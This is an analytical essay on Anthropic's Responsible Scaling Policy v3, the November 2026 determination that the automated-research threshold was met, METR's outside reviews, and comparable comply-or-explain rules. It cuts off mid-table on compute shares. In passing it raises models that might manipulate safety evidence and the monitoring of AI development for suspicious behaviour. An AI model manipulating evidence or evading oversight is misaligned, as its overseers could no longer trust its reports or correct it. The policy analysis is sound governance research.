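Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and split the other old commitments in two. The first part contains plans, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic supports but does not promise to follow alone. These recommendations now include the old commitment to security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

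Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two duties to publish. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report that describes the main threats, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", but it promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken goals just because it could not reach them.

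| | Before 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Default at a threshold | The required safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic's own plans and a published account of the risk |
| If Anthropic is unsure about a crossing | It applies the stronger safeguards | The threshold for automated research is not met until Anthropic determines that it is |
| If strong safeguards are missing | No further training or deployment | An explanation in the next Risk Report |
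| Reviewer | Mainly Anthropic's own leadership | Anthropic's leadership, with outside reviewers in some cases |

The change in the second row is easy to underestimate. A company that could not tell whether its model was dangerous previously had to act as if it was, but the new rule lets it carry on while it studies the data.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

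The argument is reasonable, but it does not fully explain the change. The old escape clause already covered careless competitors, and Anthropic removed the pause in advance, acknowledging in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund give the best reason for doing so. A company that keeps a strict rule and plans to use the exception will have to argue that its own model adds little to the risk, and it would be tempted to argue this whether or not it was true.

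A second argument is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Suppose a pause would delay the company by three months, and staff think there is an even chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. Declaring a crossing would make the delay certain, while ordering another round of tests might avoid it. A stronger required response increases this incentive, so outsiders can put less trust in a company's report that it is below the threshold.

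This is a serious problem for any trigger where the party it binds also judges whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's solution was to make declaring a crossing less burdensome. It could instead have given an outside body the power to decide. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's answer that few organisations are ready even to review its reports, which is a smaller job. They reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them.

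Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, points out in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had said that it might. He admits that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

### The case against the change

Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI closely, argues in the review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, though they largely accept its reasons for the change.

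Their stronger point is that a pause by a leading developer would have been a great sacrifice, signaling to everyone that the developer thought the danger was real, and this might have led governments to act. They argue that a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the company's decision to continue will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades itself and decides what to redact.

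They came to a fairly favourable view of the change. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they thought little was lost. They valued the information about models in internal use, which no other leading company published in the same structured way. They also liked a new promise to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and no more expensive to adopt. They concluded that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

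This argument depends heavily on their low expectation of a pause. If the old promise had even a 10% chance of stopping a dangerous model, removing it was a substantial loss, and a report would have to change somebody's decision to make up for it.

### The threshold for automated research

The most important threshold in version 3.4 concerns AI that automates research and development, because fast progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two tests is satisfied:

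- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research

For the second test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the previous rate of progress. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

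Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, baseline progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 a year, a factor of 3 from more computing power times a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Anthropic would therefore need to see scale multiplied by 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. In general, the test requires the square of the baseline's yearly multiplier.

The baseline is open to dispute. Anthropic compares the current pace of progress both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second comparison makes the test harder to meet if there was a fast period before AI contributed much. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how it would treat a case where progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI brought it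 back to the old pace. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because a steady trend gives no reason to expect an explosion.

This was at least the third definition in six months. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, and an April revision changed how Anthropic would apply it. The February rewrite also removed a lower threshold, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Each revision is defensible, since nobody has measured such an acceleration before, but the changes make it hard for outsiders to say when the company should have spoken up.

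### Plans for Anthropic, recommendations for everyone

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's own plans are considerably weaker than what it recommends for the industry.

| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse by outsiders | Ambitious security research, and internal testers who find more ways around the safeguards than its public bounty programmes do | A strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes much more able to cause a catastrophe |
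| Insiders | Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats and suspicious behaviour | Controls on every employee, up to and including the chief executive |
| The models themselves | Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and of the testing methods | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals, allowing for the chance that AI has manipulated the evidence |

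The recommendation on insiders bears most directly on power concentration. A chief executive with unrestricted access to a system that can do the work of a research company could use it for purposes the board never approved. Anthropic recommends strong internal barriers, monitoring and a usage policy that even its most privileged technical staff cannot bypass.

Anthropic's own plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", would record suspicious behaviour but does not commit the company to preventing the chief executive from acting. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say on each Risk Report, which would include the published account of how well the company monitors the chief executive. But at least 200 employees see the full report, which makes an omission riskier, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

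### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic approached the threshold while preparing to sell shares to the public. In its original prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that this had happened in the past, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

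Anthropic released its latest model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the company said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The next day Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the three filings, quotes the new wording. Anthropic wrote that it had determined it met the threshold because of its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than its observations of current models. It was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports.

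Zinner points out that the two documents can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows a determination based on expectation, which is sensible because the research behind a fast new model is over by the time the model's test results arrive. But the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors who read a risk factor in a share prospectus learned of the crossing before the people who follow Anthropic's safety publications.

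### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Much of the reaction concerned whether the determination came too late. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had published its own findings from an investigation inside Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, estimated the ratio at roughly 2, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and thought that AI probably caused most of the increase.

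The next day, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed already. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. After the Mythos 5.2 release, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's other risk judgements but accused it of "gaslighting" readers about automated research, given what METR had just found.

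METR's range extends well to either side of the threshold, which shows how hard the question is. In the policy's example, normal progress is a factor of 9 a year and the threshold is a factor of 81. A ratio of 1.3 means a factor of about 17, and a ratio of 3 means 729. The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic was fairly confident that progress sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI. If so, 2025 belongs in the baseline, and progress has to be faster still to count as double.

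The evidence in early November therefore supported "about at the threshold" better than a firm yes or a firm no. The pre-2026 rule required a model to be sufficiently far from the threshold, so such a finding would have counted as a crossing.

The episode offers some support for Anthropic's claim that companies make more honest declarations when the consequences are lighter. Anthropic declared that it had met its most far-reaching threshold before it thought any released model had done so, which would have been unlikely if a pause had followed. But the company may have had other reasons. METR's findings had just made it awkward to say nothing, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. A declaration could also help to sell shares. DoNews noted that the disclosures drew attention to Anthropic's technical strength as well as to possible safety constraints.

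### What the determination required

By early December, the determination had not visibly slowed the company. The share sale went ahead. Ingram (2026) reports in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, before trading began on 19 November. Anthropic's web page for the policy, updated on 2 December, still listed the July text as the current version.

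The policy required little else immediately, partly because of how Anthropic worded the determination. Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, asks for one. Otherwise, review is compulsory only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has determined crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's determination referred to future models and its overall progress, so on a narrow reading no existing model qualifies. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days, but only when it has a model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

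A narrow reading would be hard to defend in public, because Anthropic's summary of its plans at this threshold includes external review without either condition. The next Risk Report should show whether Anthropic adopts that reading. It is due by mid-February 2027, since the last one came out in mid-August.

The policy still contains a limited pause commitment. If Anthropic has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But a company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that its rivals are far behind. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the original prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. That would be hard to reconcile with a claim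 to a comfortable lead.

The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand more of Anthropic. The Board must approve changes to the policy, and the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the Board and request outside reviews. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and a major part of its case for continuing is that Anthropic adds little to that risk. This gives each a veto, but only if Anthropic describes its own reasoning in those terms. Mowshowitz believes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

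### What the outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on automated research since the first Risk Report, in February 2026. In that report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it.

The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also noted that the overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Nine months later, Anthropic met the threshold through acceleration rather than full automation. METR accepted the report's conclusion on other grounds,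 including its own tests of the model. Without them, it would probably have disagreed.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored so well on these tests that the results could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A threshold that depends on such a test stops working just when it matters most. Anthropic disclosed this problem, along with an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which suggests that it was not only trying to look good.

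On the central question, though, the public version of the report was misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a true figure above 2 "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe in July was low but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

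"Less than 2" was accurate but left out the most useful fact, how close the estimate was to 2. Shareholders and the public could not have spotted this from the published text. METR could because it had read the private version, so the review seems to have been worthwhile because of that access.

The terms of access have improved since. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section of the August report. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not do so or redact anything. On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement the company likens to bank examiners who work inside a bank.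 Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of closer access, shows how much redaction rights still matter. Anthropic provided extensive internal data and let METR publish its main conclusions freely. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety concern but also protects its commercial secrets. Anthropic based its determination five days later on those forecasts, so the public has to take both the company's word and METR's.

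METR's check of Mythos 5.2 was shorter and more limited. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but its observations dated from 23 September and relied on ordinary remote access and some information from the company. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Such a check can help with the policy's first test, whether AI could replace the researchers, but is of little help with the second, because only people inside the company can see the pace of progress across several models.

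### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals retained firmer commitments on paper. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If a model could improve itself at the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the standard. A comply-or-explain exception allows OpenAI to relax these default requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, but only after publicly acknowledging the change.

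Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case review before a model that has reached a critical capability level is released externally. The company said it was extending these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A model that reaches the threshold therefore needs a decision before release, but Google's own governance bodies make that decision. According to Semafor, the leaders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single developer can slow down without regulation.

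## What makes a duty to explain change decisions

The choice of reviewer probably explains much of the difference in results between the seven cases. It cannot explain all of the difference, because British companies came to follow most of their governance code even though Arcot and colleagues found weak monitoring and many standard explanations.

### The cases side by side

The Bank of England's letters and the ESRB's recommendations form one case but have separate rows here because their reviewers differ so much.

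| Case | Trigger | Default | Addressee | Reviewer | If the explanation is bad | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel buffer guide | Credit gap above 2 points | Buffer set by the formula | National authority | Often nobody with real power | Usually nothing | No measurable link between guide and buffers |
| UK governance code | None, applies every year | The code's provisions | Listed company | Shareholders | Lost votes or share sales, in theory | Compliance rose from 77% to 91%, with mostly poor reasons |
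| Bank of England letters | Inflation over a point from target | None, only a duty to write | Governor | Chancellor | Nothing | At least 41 letters, no consistent effect on interest rates |
| ESRB recommendations | Two-thirds vote of its board | The recommended action | Government, supervisor or EU body | The same board | A report to other EU institutions | On one early recommendation, most acted within a few years, Italy a decade late |
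| Nunn-McCurdy Act | Unit cost 25% or 50% over baseline | Termination | Secretary of Defense | Nobody outside the department | Nothing automatic | About one refusal to certify per 20 critical breaches |
| Kentucky bail law | Risk score below 14 | Release without money bail | Judge | Nobody in practice | Nothing | Rise of 13 points, more than half of it gone by 2016 |
| Digital Markets Act | Size thresholds | Designation as a gatekeeper | Technology company | Commission, then courts | Designation | TikTok failed, four other services escaped |
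| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's own determination | Its own plans and a public Risk Report | Anthropic | Its leadership, sometimes METR | Criticism | Threshold declared in 2026, no visible slowdown by early December |

A bad explanation brings the default into force only under the Digital Markets Act. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a programme ends if the certification is missing, but not if it is merely unconvincing.

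### When explaining costs less than acting

A simple cost model helps to make sense of these results. It is original to this comparison, and nobody has tested it. It assumes that an addressee acts when acting costs it less than explaining inaction. These are costs to the addressee, such as lobbying, extra work and blame, and they may bear little relation to the costs for everyone else. The duty works only if:

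cost of a justified explanation < cost of acting < cost of an unjustified explanation

An addressee with a good reason to hold back will then explain, and one without a good reason will act. If reviewers cannot tell good explanations from bad ones, both are equally burdensome to give. When explaining is less burdensome than acting, addressees write boilerplate even if the danger is real. When it is more burdensome, they comply even if the alarm is false, and this box-ticking has the same effect as an automatic trigger.

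Part of the cost of explaining is the effort of writing, and the rest depends on the reviewer:

cost of explaining = effort of writing + chance of rejection × cost of rejection

Suppose acting imposes a burden of 10 units on an authority, writing an explanation imposes 1, and a rejected explanation brings a penalty. A good reviewer rejects 60% of unjustified explanations and 10% of justified ones. Any penalty between 15 and 90 units then makes the authority better off acting when it has no good reason not to, and explaining when it does. With a penalty of 50, for example, the expected burden of explaining is 1 + 0.6 × 50 = 31 units if the explanation is unjustified and 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 if it is justified. With a worse reviewer, who rejects 30% of unjustified explanations and 25% of justified ones, the penalty has to be between 30 and 36. Nobody could set it that accurately, especially since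 acting is a greater burden for some authorities than for others. A heavier penalty is therefore a poor substitute for a reviewer who can judge the reasons.

The model fits the governance codes fairly well. Naming a senior independent director is easy for a company, so the mild discomfort of announcing a departure from the code was often enough to make it comply. By contrast, a Secretary of Defense finds it far harder to cancel a missile than to sign a certification.

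Kentucky fits less well, because judges could give their explanation in a few words on the phone, yet release without money bail still rose. Albright suggests that the presumption protected judges from blame, which would account for the rise. A default can encourage action by making it safer to act, as well as by making it harder to hold back.

### A hundred crossings

Whether such a duty is worth having depends on how much harm it does to society. Suppose an indicator crosses its threshold 100 times and 30 of the crossings signal real dangers. A needless action does 1 unit of harm, and failing to act on a real danger does 5. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the indicator misses no dangers.

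| Arrangement | Dangers caught | Needless actions | Credibility | Brittleness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 30 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 70 |
| Open discretion | 10 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Well-reviewed duty | 24 | 14 | 80% | 20% | 6 × 5 + 14 = 44 |
| Badly reviewed duty | 12 | 5 | 40% | 7% | 18 × 5 + 5 = 95 |

The duty to explain performs best when it is well reviewed, even though authorities misread some of the evidence and reviewers accept some bad reasons. With poor review, it is barely better than open discretion and clearly worse than the automatic trigger. If authorities under the duty take 14 needless actions, they must catch at least 19 of the 30 dangers for the duty to outperform the automatic trigger.

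The ranking also depends on the loss from each missed danger. The automatic trigger misses none, so its total loss is always 70. The well-reviewed duty has a total loss of 14 + 6 × the loss per missed danger, so it does worse than the automatic trigger when the loss per missed danger is above 56 ÷ 6, or about 9.3. Open discretion has the lowest total loss when the loss per missed danger is below 1.

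An automatic rule may therefore be best for disasters that are cheap to guard against, despite its 70 false alarms. But this assumes legislators would keep the rule, and they might well repeal one that misfired 70 times in 100.

The example also leaves out the burden of review. Under the well-reviewed duty, the authority acts 38 times and gives 62 explanations, which someone has to judge. The duty saves 26 units compared with the automatic trigger, so review is worthwhile only if the burden per explanation is less than 26 ÷ 62, or about 0.42 units.

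Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study this trade-off more formally. In their model, a principal, such as a company's head office, sets limits for a better-informed agent, such as a division manager who wants to spend too much. The principal can pay for an audit that shows how much spending is justified. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause, under which the manager can either spend freely up to a limit or ask for an audit and receive the amount it supports. This rule also restrains managers who do not ask for an audit, because they cannot get a larger budget by pretending to need it. Auditing everyone is never the best policy, however cheap audits are.

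Under inaction bias, the agent instead wants to do too little, so the limit becomes a minimum. However, the principal in this model always learns the truth from an audit and then decides what the agent may do. The result therefore supports a rebuttable presumption with a capable reviewer better than it supports a bare duty to explain. Germany's fiscal rule, one of the paper's real examples, has a similar structure. Since 2010, it has let the government exceed its limit in a natural disaster or unusual emergency, but parliament must approve this along with a plan to make up the excess.

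### How an audience changes a decision

The cost model assumes that addressees already know what they think, but having to justify a decision can change how people reach it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

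An earlier experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), shows why these conditions matter. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, a measure of how far people saw several sides of an issue and connected them.

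| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex terms when they had an audience whose views they did not know, but only if they had not yet taken a position. People who had already taken a position thought in simpler terms if they expected to defend it. Among those who wrote down their thoughts before answering, people who knew the audience's views gave answers closer to those views. On a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal, the average answer was 5.49 for a liberal audience, 4.37 for a conservative one and 4.80 with no audience. Complexity scores were low in every group, though, and seeing more sides of an issue does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

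These results pose a problem for comply-or-explain duties, because the addressee can learn from a published default what the audience wants. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, make the related criticism that experimenters in laboratory research usually hide what they consider a good way to decide. People in organisations often know what their evaluators expect, so they may copy an accepted practice even when it is bad.

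*Do the Right Thing*, which used a simulated meeting with advertising professionals, also found that accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than what was most accurate. Boards that tick boxes may be doing the same. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found that accountability had many benefits but warned that the results do not always apply to public administration.

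The timing of the explanation is easier to change than its audience. The Governor of the Bank of England usually writes the explanation after the interest rate committee has voted, and a Kentucky judge could decide on money bail before finding a reason for it. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, tested the opposite order on serving Chinese judges, some of whom received material meant to make them dislike the defendant. The material had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding. A compulsory pause worked about as well, so slowing down may matter more than writing.

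Liu also found that bias grew stronger when judges delegated the writing of reasons. The same problem could arise in any authority or company whose staff draft the explanations for someone else's decisions. Even a well-argued explanation may conceal the real reason. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) showed that judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify biased rulings.

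Written reasons may also draw people towards the default. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes four experiments on cases where the formal rule conflicts with fairness. According to a summary on Bar-Ilan University's *judicial decision making* page, judges who gave written reasons tended to stay closer to the formal law. This helps when the default is right, but it makes people more likely to comply mechanically when the alarm is false.

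### Written reasons in medicine

Medicine provides better evidence on the duty itself, because researchers have randomly assigned some doctors to give reasons. Hedt and Gersema, in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, describe a trial with 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles, some of whom had to record a reason in the patient's file when they prescribed antibiotics. They report that this and a second intervention each cut inappropriate prescribing by 16 to 18 percentage points compared with the control group, but that seems to be the raw fall, before subtracting the control group's own improvement. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, puts the effect of requiring reasons at 7 points. An earlier, smaller pilot found no significant effect.

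The improvement depended on keeping the requirement. In the year after it ended, inappropriate prescribing among these doctors rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the rate in control clinics fell from about 14% to 12%, narrowing the gap from about 8 points to 2. In Kentucky the effect faded even though the duty remained in force. One likely explanation for the difference is that other clinicians could read a doctor's reason in the patient's file, whereas a judge gave reasons to a court officer by phone.

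*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial with 371 clinicians in 60 practices. When clinicians ordered a prostate test for a man aged 76 or over, or a urine test for an older woman without a specific reason, a pop-up warned of possible harms and asked for a justification. If they left it blank, "No justification given" appeared in the patient's record. After 18 months, the annual rate of prostate tests had fallen by 8.7 per 100 patients relative to the rate among clinicians who received only training, and the rate of urine tests had fallen by 5.5. For overtreatment of diabetes, where clinicians saw warnings but did not have to justify their decisions, the relative fall was only 1.4.

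This pattern suggests that the justification mattered, but the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the warnings, and taking a patient off a drug is harder than skipping a test. Prostate testing also barely changed among clinicians who saw the pop-up, and most of the difference came from a rise in the comparison group. For the urine result, Persell and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians may have recorded more reasons without ordering fewer tests. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that the effect on urine tests lasted after the intervention ended, but the effect on prostate tests did not.

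Reasons can become meaningless when nobody seems to read them. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied 4.4 million automatic warnings about drug orders at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 95% of them. They selected no reason for 38% of the overrides, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only describes what they had just done. Of the reasons they typed themselves, 68% were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

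Yet two pharmacists examined 307 of the overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, so a bad explanation does not prove that the decision was wrong. The hospitals' software issued more than three warnings for every drug ordered for an inpatient, mostly about duplicate drugs, and doctors had good grounds to dismiss many of them. But for warnings about newly recorded drug allergies, the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate, and the recorded reasons would have been little help to a hospital trying to find the other 21.

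Even a stock phrase can be useful if someone can check it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, the most common reason given was "will monitor as recommended". A reviewer could look in the patient's file a month later to see whether the doctor had done so.

### What the stronger cases have in common

The most important feature is probably a reviewer who is independent of the addressee and understands the subject well enough to test the reasons. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission has both the independence and the expertise. The ESRB's board has the expertise but less independence, and METR has no power over Anthropic. The UK FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) acknowledged doubts about how closely anyone monitored companies' statements. The Nunn-McCurdy Act shows that even a drastic default achieves little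 if the addressee can approve its own reasons.

It is less clear how severe the consequence of a bad explanation has to be. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), from a World Bank partnership that supports citizens' oversight of governments, drew on 11 reviews of research on transparency and accountability. It found plenty of theory but limited evidence that sanctions were the key to success. The governance codes also worked with few sanctions. Under the cost model, that is expected when compliance is easy, but the codes' success gives little reason to think few sanctions would be enough when compliance means cancelling a missile or delaying an AI model.

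The party that must explain itself should also not control what triggers the duty. An inflation figure comes closer to meeting this condition than Anthropic's own determination does, but the Bank of England's letters show that a reliable trigger is not enough to change decisions.

Explanations could be better timed and give more specific reasons with little extra effort. The root cause analysis that precedes a Nunn-McCurdy certification and the FRC's request for a compliance date are useful models.

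### How much seven cases can show

Seven cases can support the modest claim that a duty to explain is unlikely to change much when the addressee would rather not act and nobody capable reads its reasons. They cannot show how much each feature contributes, because six features that a rule either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, and the cases also differ in what is at stake and how often the addressee has to decide.

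The results are not directly comparable either. The Digital Markets Act looks strong partly by definition, because a company that loses the argument becomes a gatekeeper whether or not it then treats its rivals better. The Basel figures measure what authorities chose to do, which is a harder test. Legislators determined to make a rule work may also give it both a strong reviewer and a firm default, and their determination, rather than those features, may explain its success.

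Comparisons within a single case are more reliable than comparisons between cases. Kentucky's records show an abrupt change when the presumption took effect. Edge and Liang compared countries under the same international guidance and found that those with stronger committees were more likely to raise their buffers. But neither study isolates the effect of the reviewer's quality.

The FRC could run such a test in its annual review of company reports. It could write to a random half of the companies that gave weak explanations, ask for better reasons, and compare the two groups' next reports. Its usual sample contains too few departures, so it would need a larger sample or several years of results.

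## Applying the design to AI power monitoring

Bank supervisors had decades of credit data when they wrote the guide to capital buffers. A similar rule for AI power concentration would have much less data behind it, because researchers have only recently defined the danger and have not agreed on a number that measures it. The seven cases are more useful for designing the other parts of the rule, such as who should judge an explanation for not acting and what should happen if the explanation is inadequate.

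### Defining the danger

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the extreme case as one where AI lets "a single actor or small group of actors" severely disempower most people, in a way that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". An actor must first gain power through AI, perhaps because its model is far better than anyone else's. It must then use that power against others, for example through mass surveillance or by dictating terms to governments that depend on its systems. Finally, the result must become entrenched. A ruler with loyal AI systems, for instance, may no longer need the generals and officials who could once have staged a coup.

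A monitor should try to detect a gain in power as it happens, because by the later stages the harm has begun and few people may be left who can respond. But gaining power is often innocent, as when a company builds a better model and wins customers, so crossing a threshold should trigger an inquiry rather than a punishment.

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in September 2025, would describe power in more detail. It treats power as a relation between two actors, such as a technology company and a government. For each pair, it would record the resources one actor has, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can influence, how much it changes the probability of those actions, and the burden this places on both sides. The index has no values yet. Experts would choose its indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews.

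The pairwise approach would catch power that a total would hide, such as a small developer's power over a ministry that cannot function without its model. However, a trigger needs one number that outsiders can check, and the index is designed not to reduce power to one number. It would be more useful as a list of questions for investigators after a simpler indicator has crossed its threshold.

### Three possible indicators

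The most promising simple indicator is computing capacity, or compute, because developers need it to train and run their models. The research organisation Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025, from which their shares can be calculated.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
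|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
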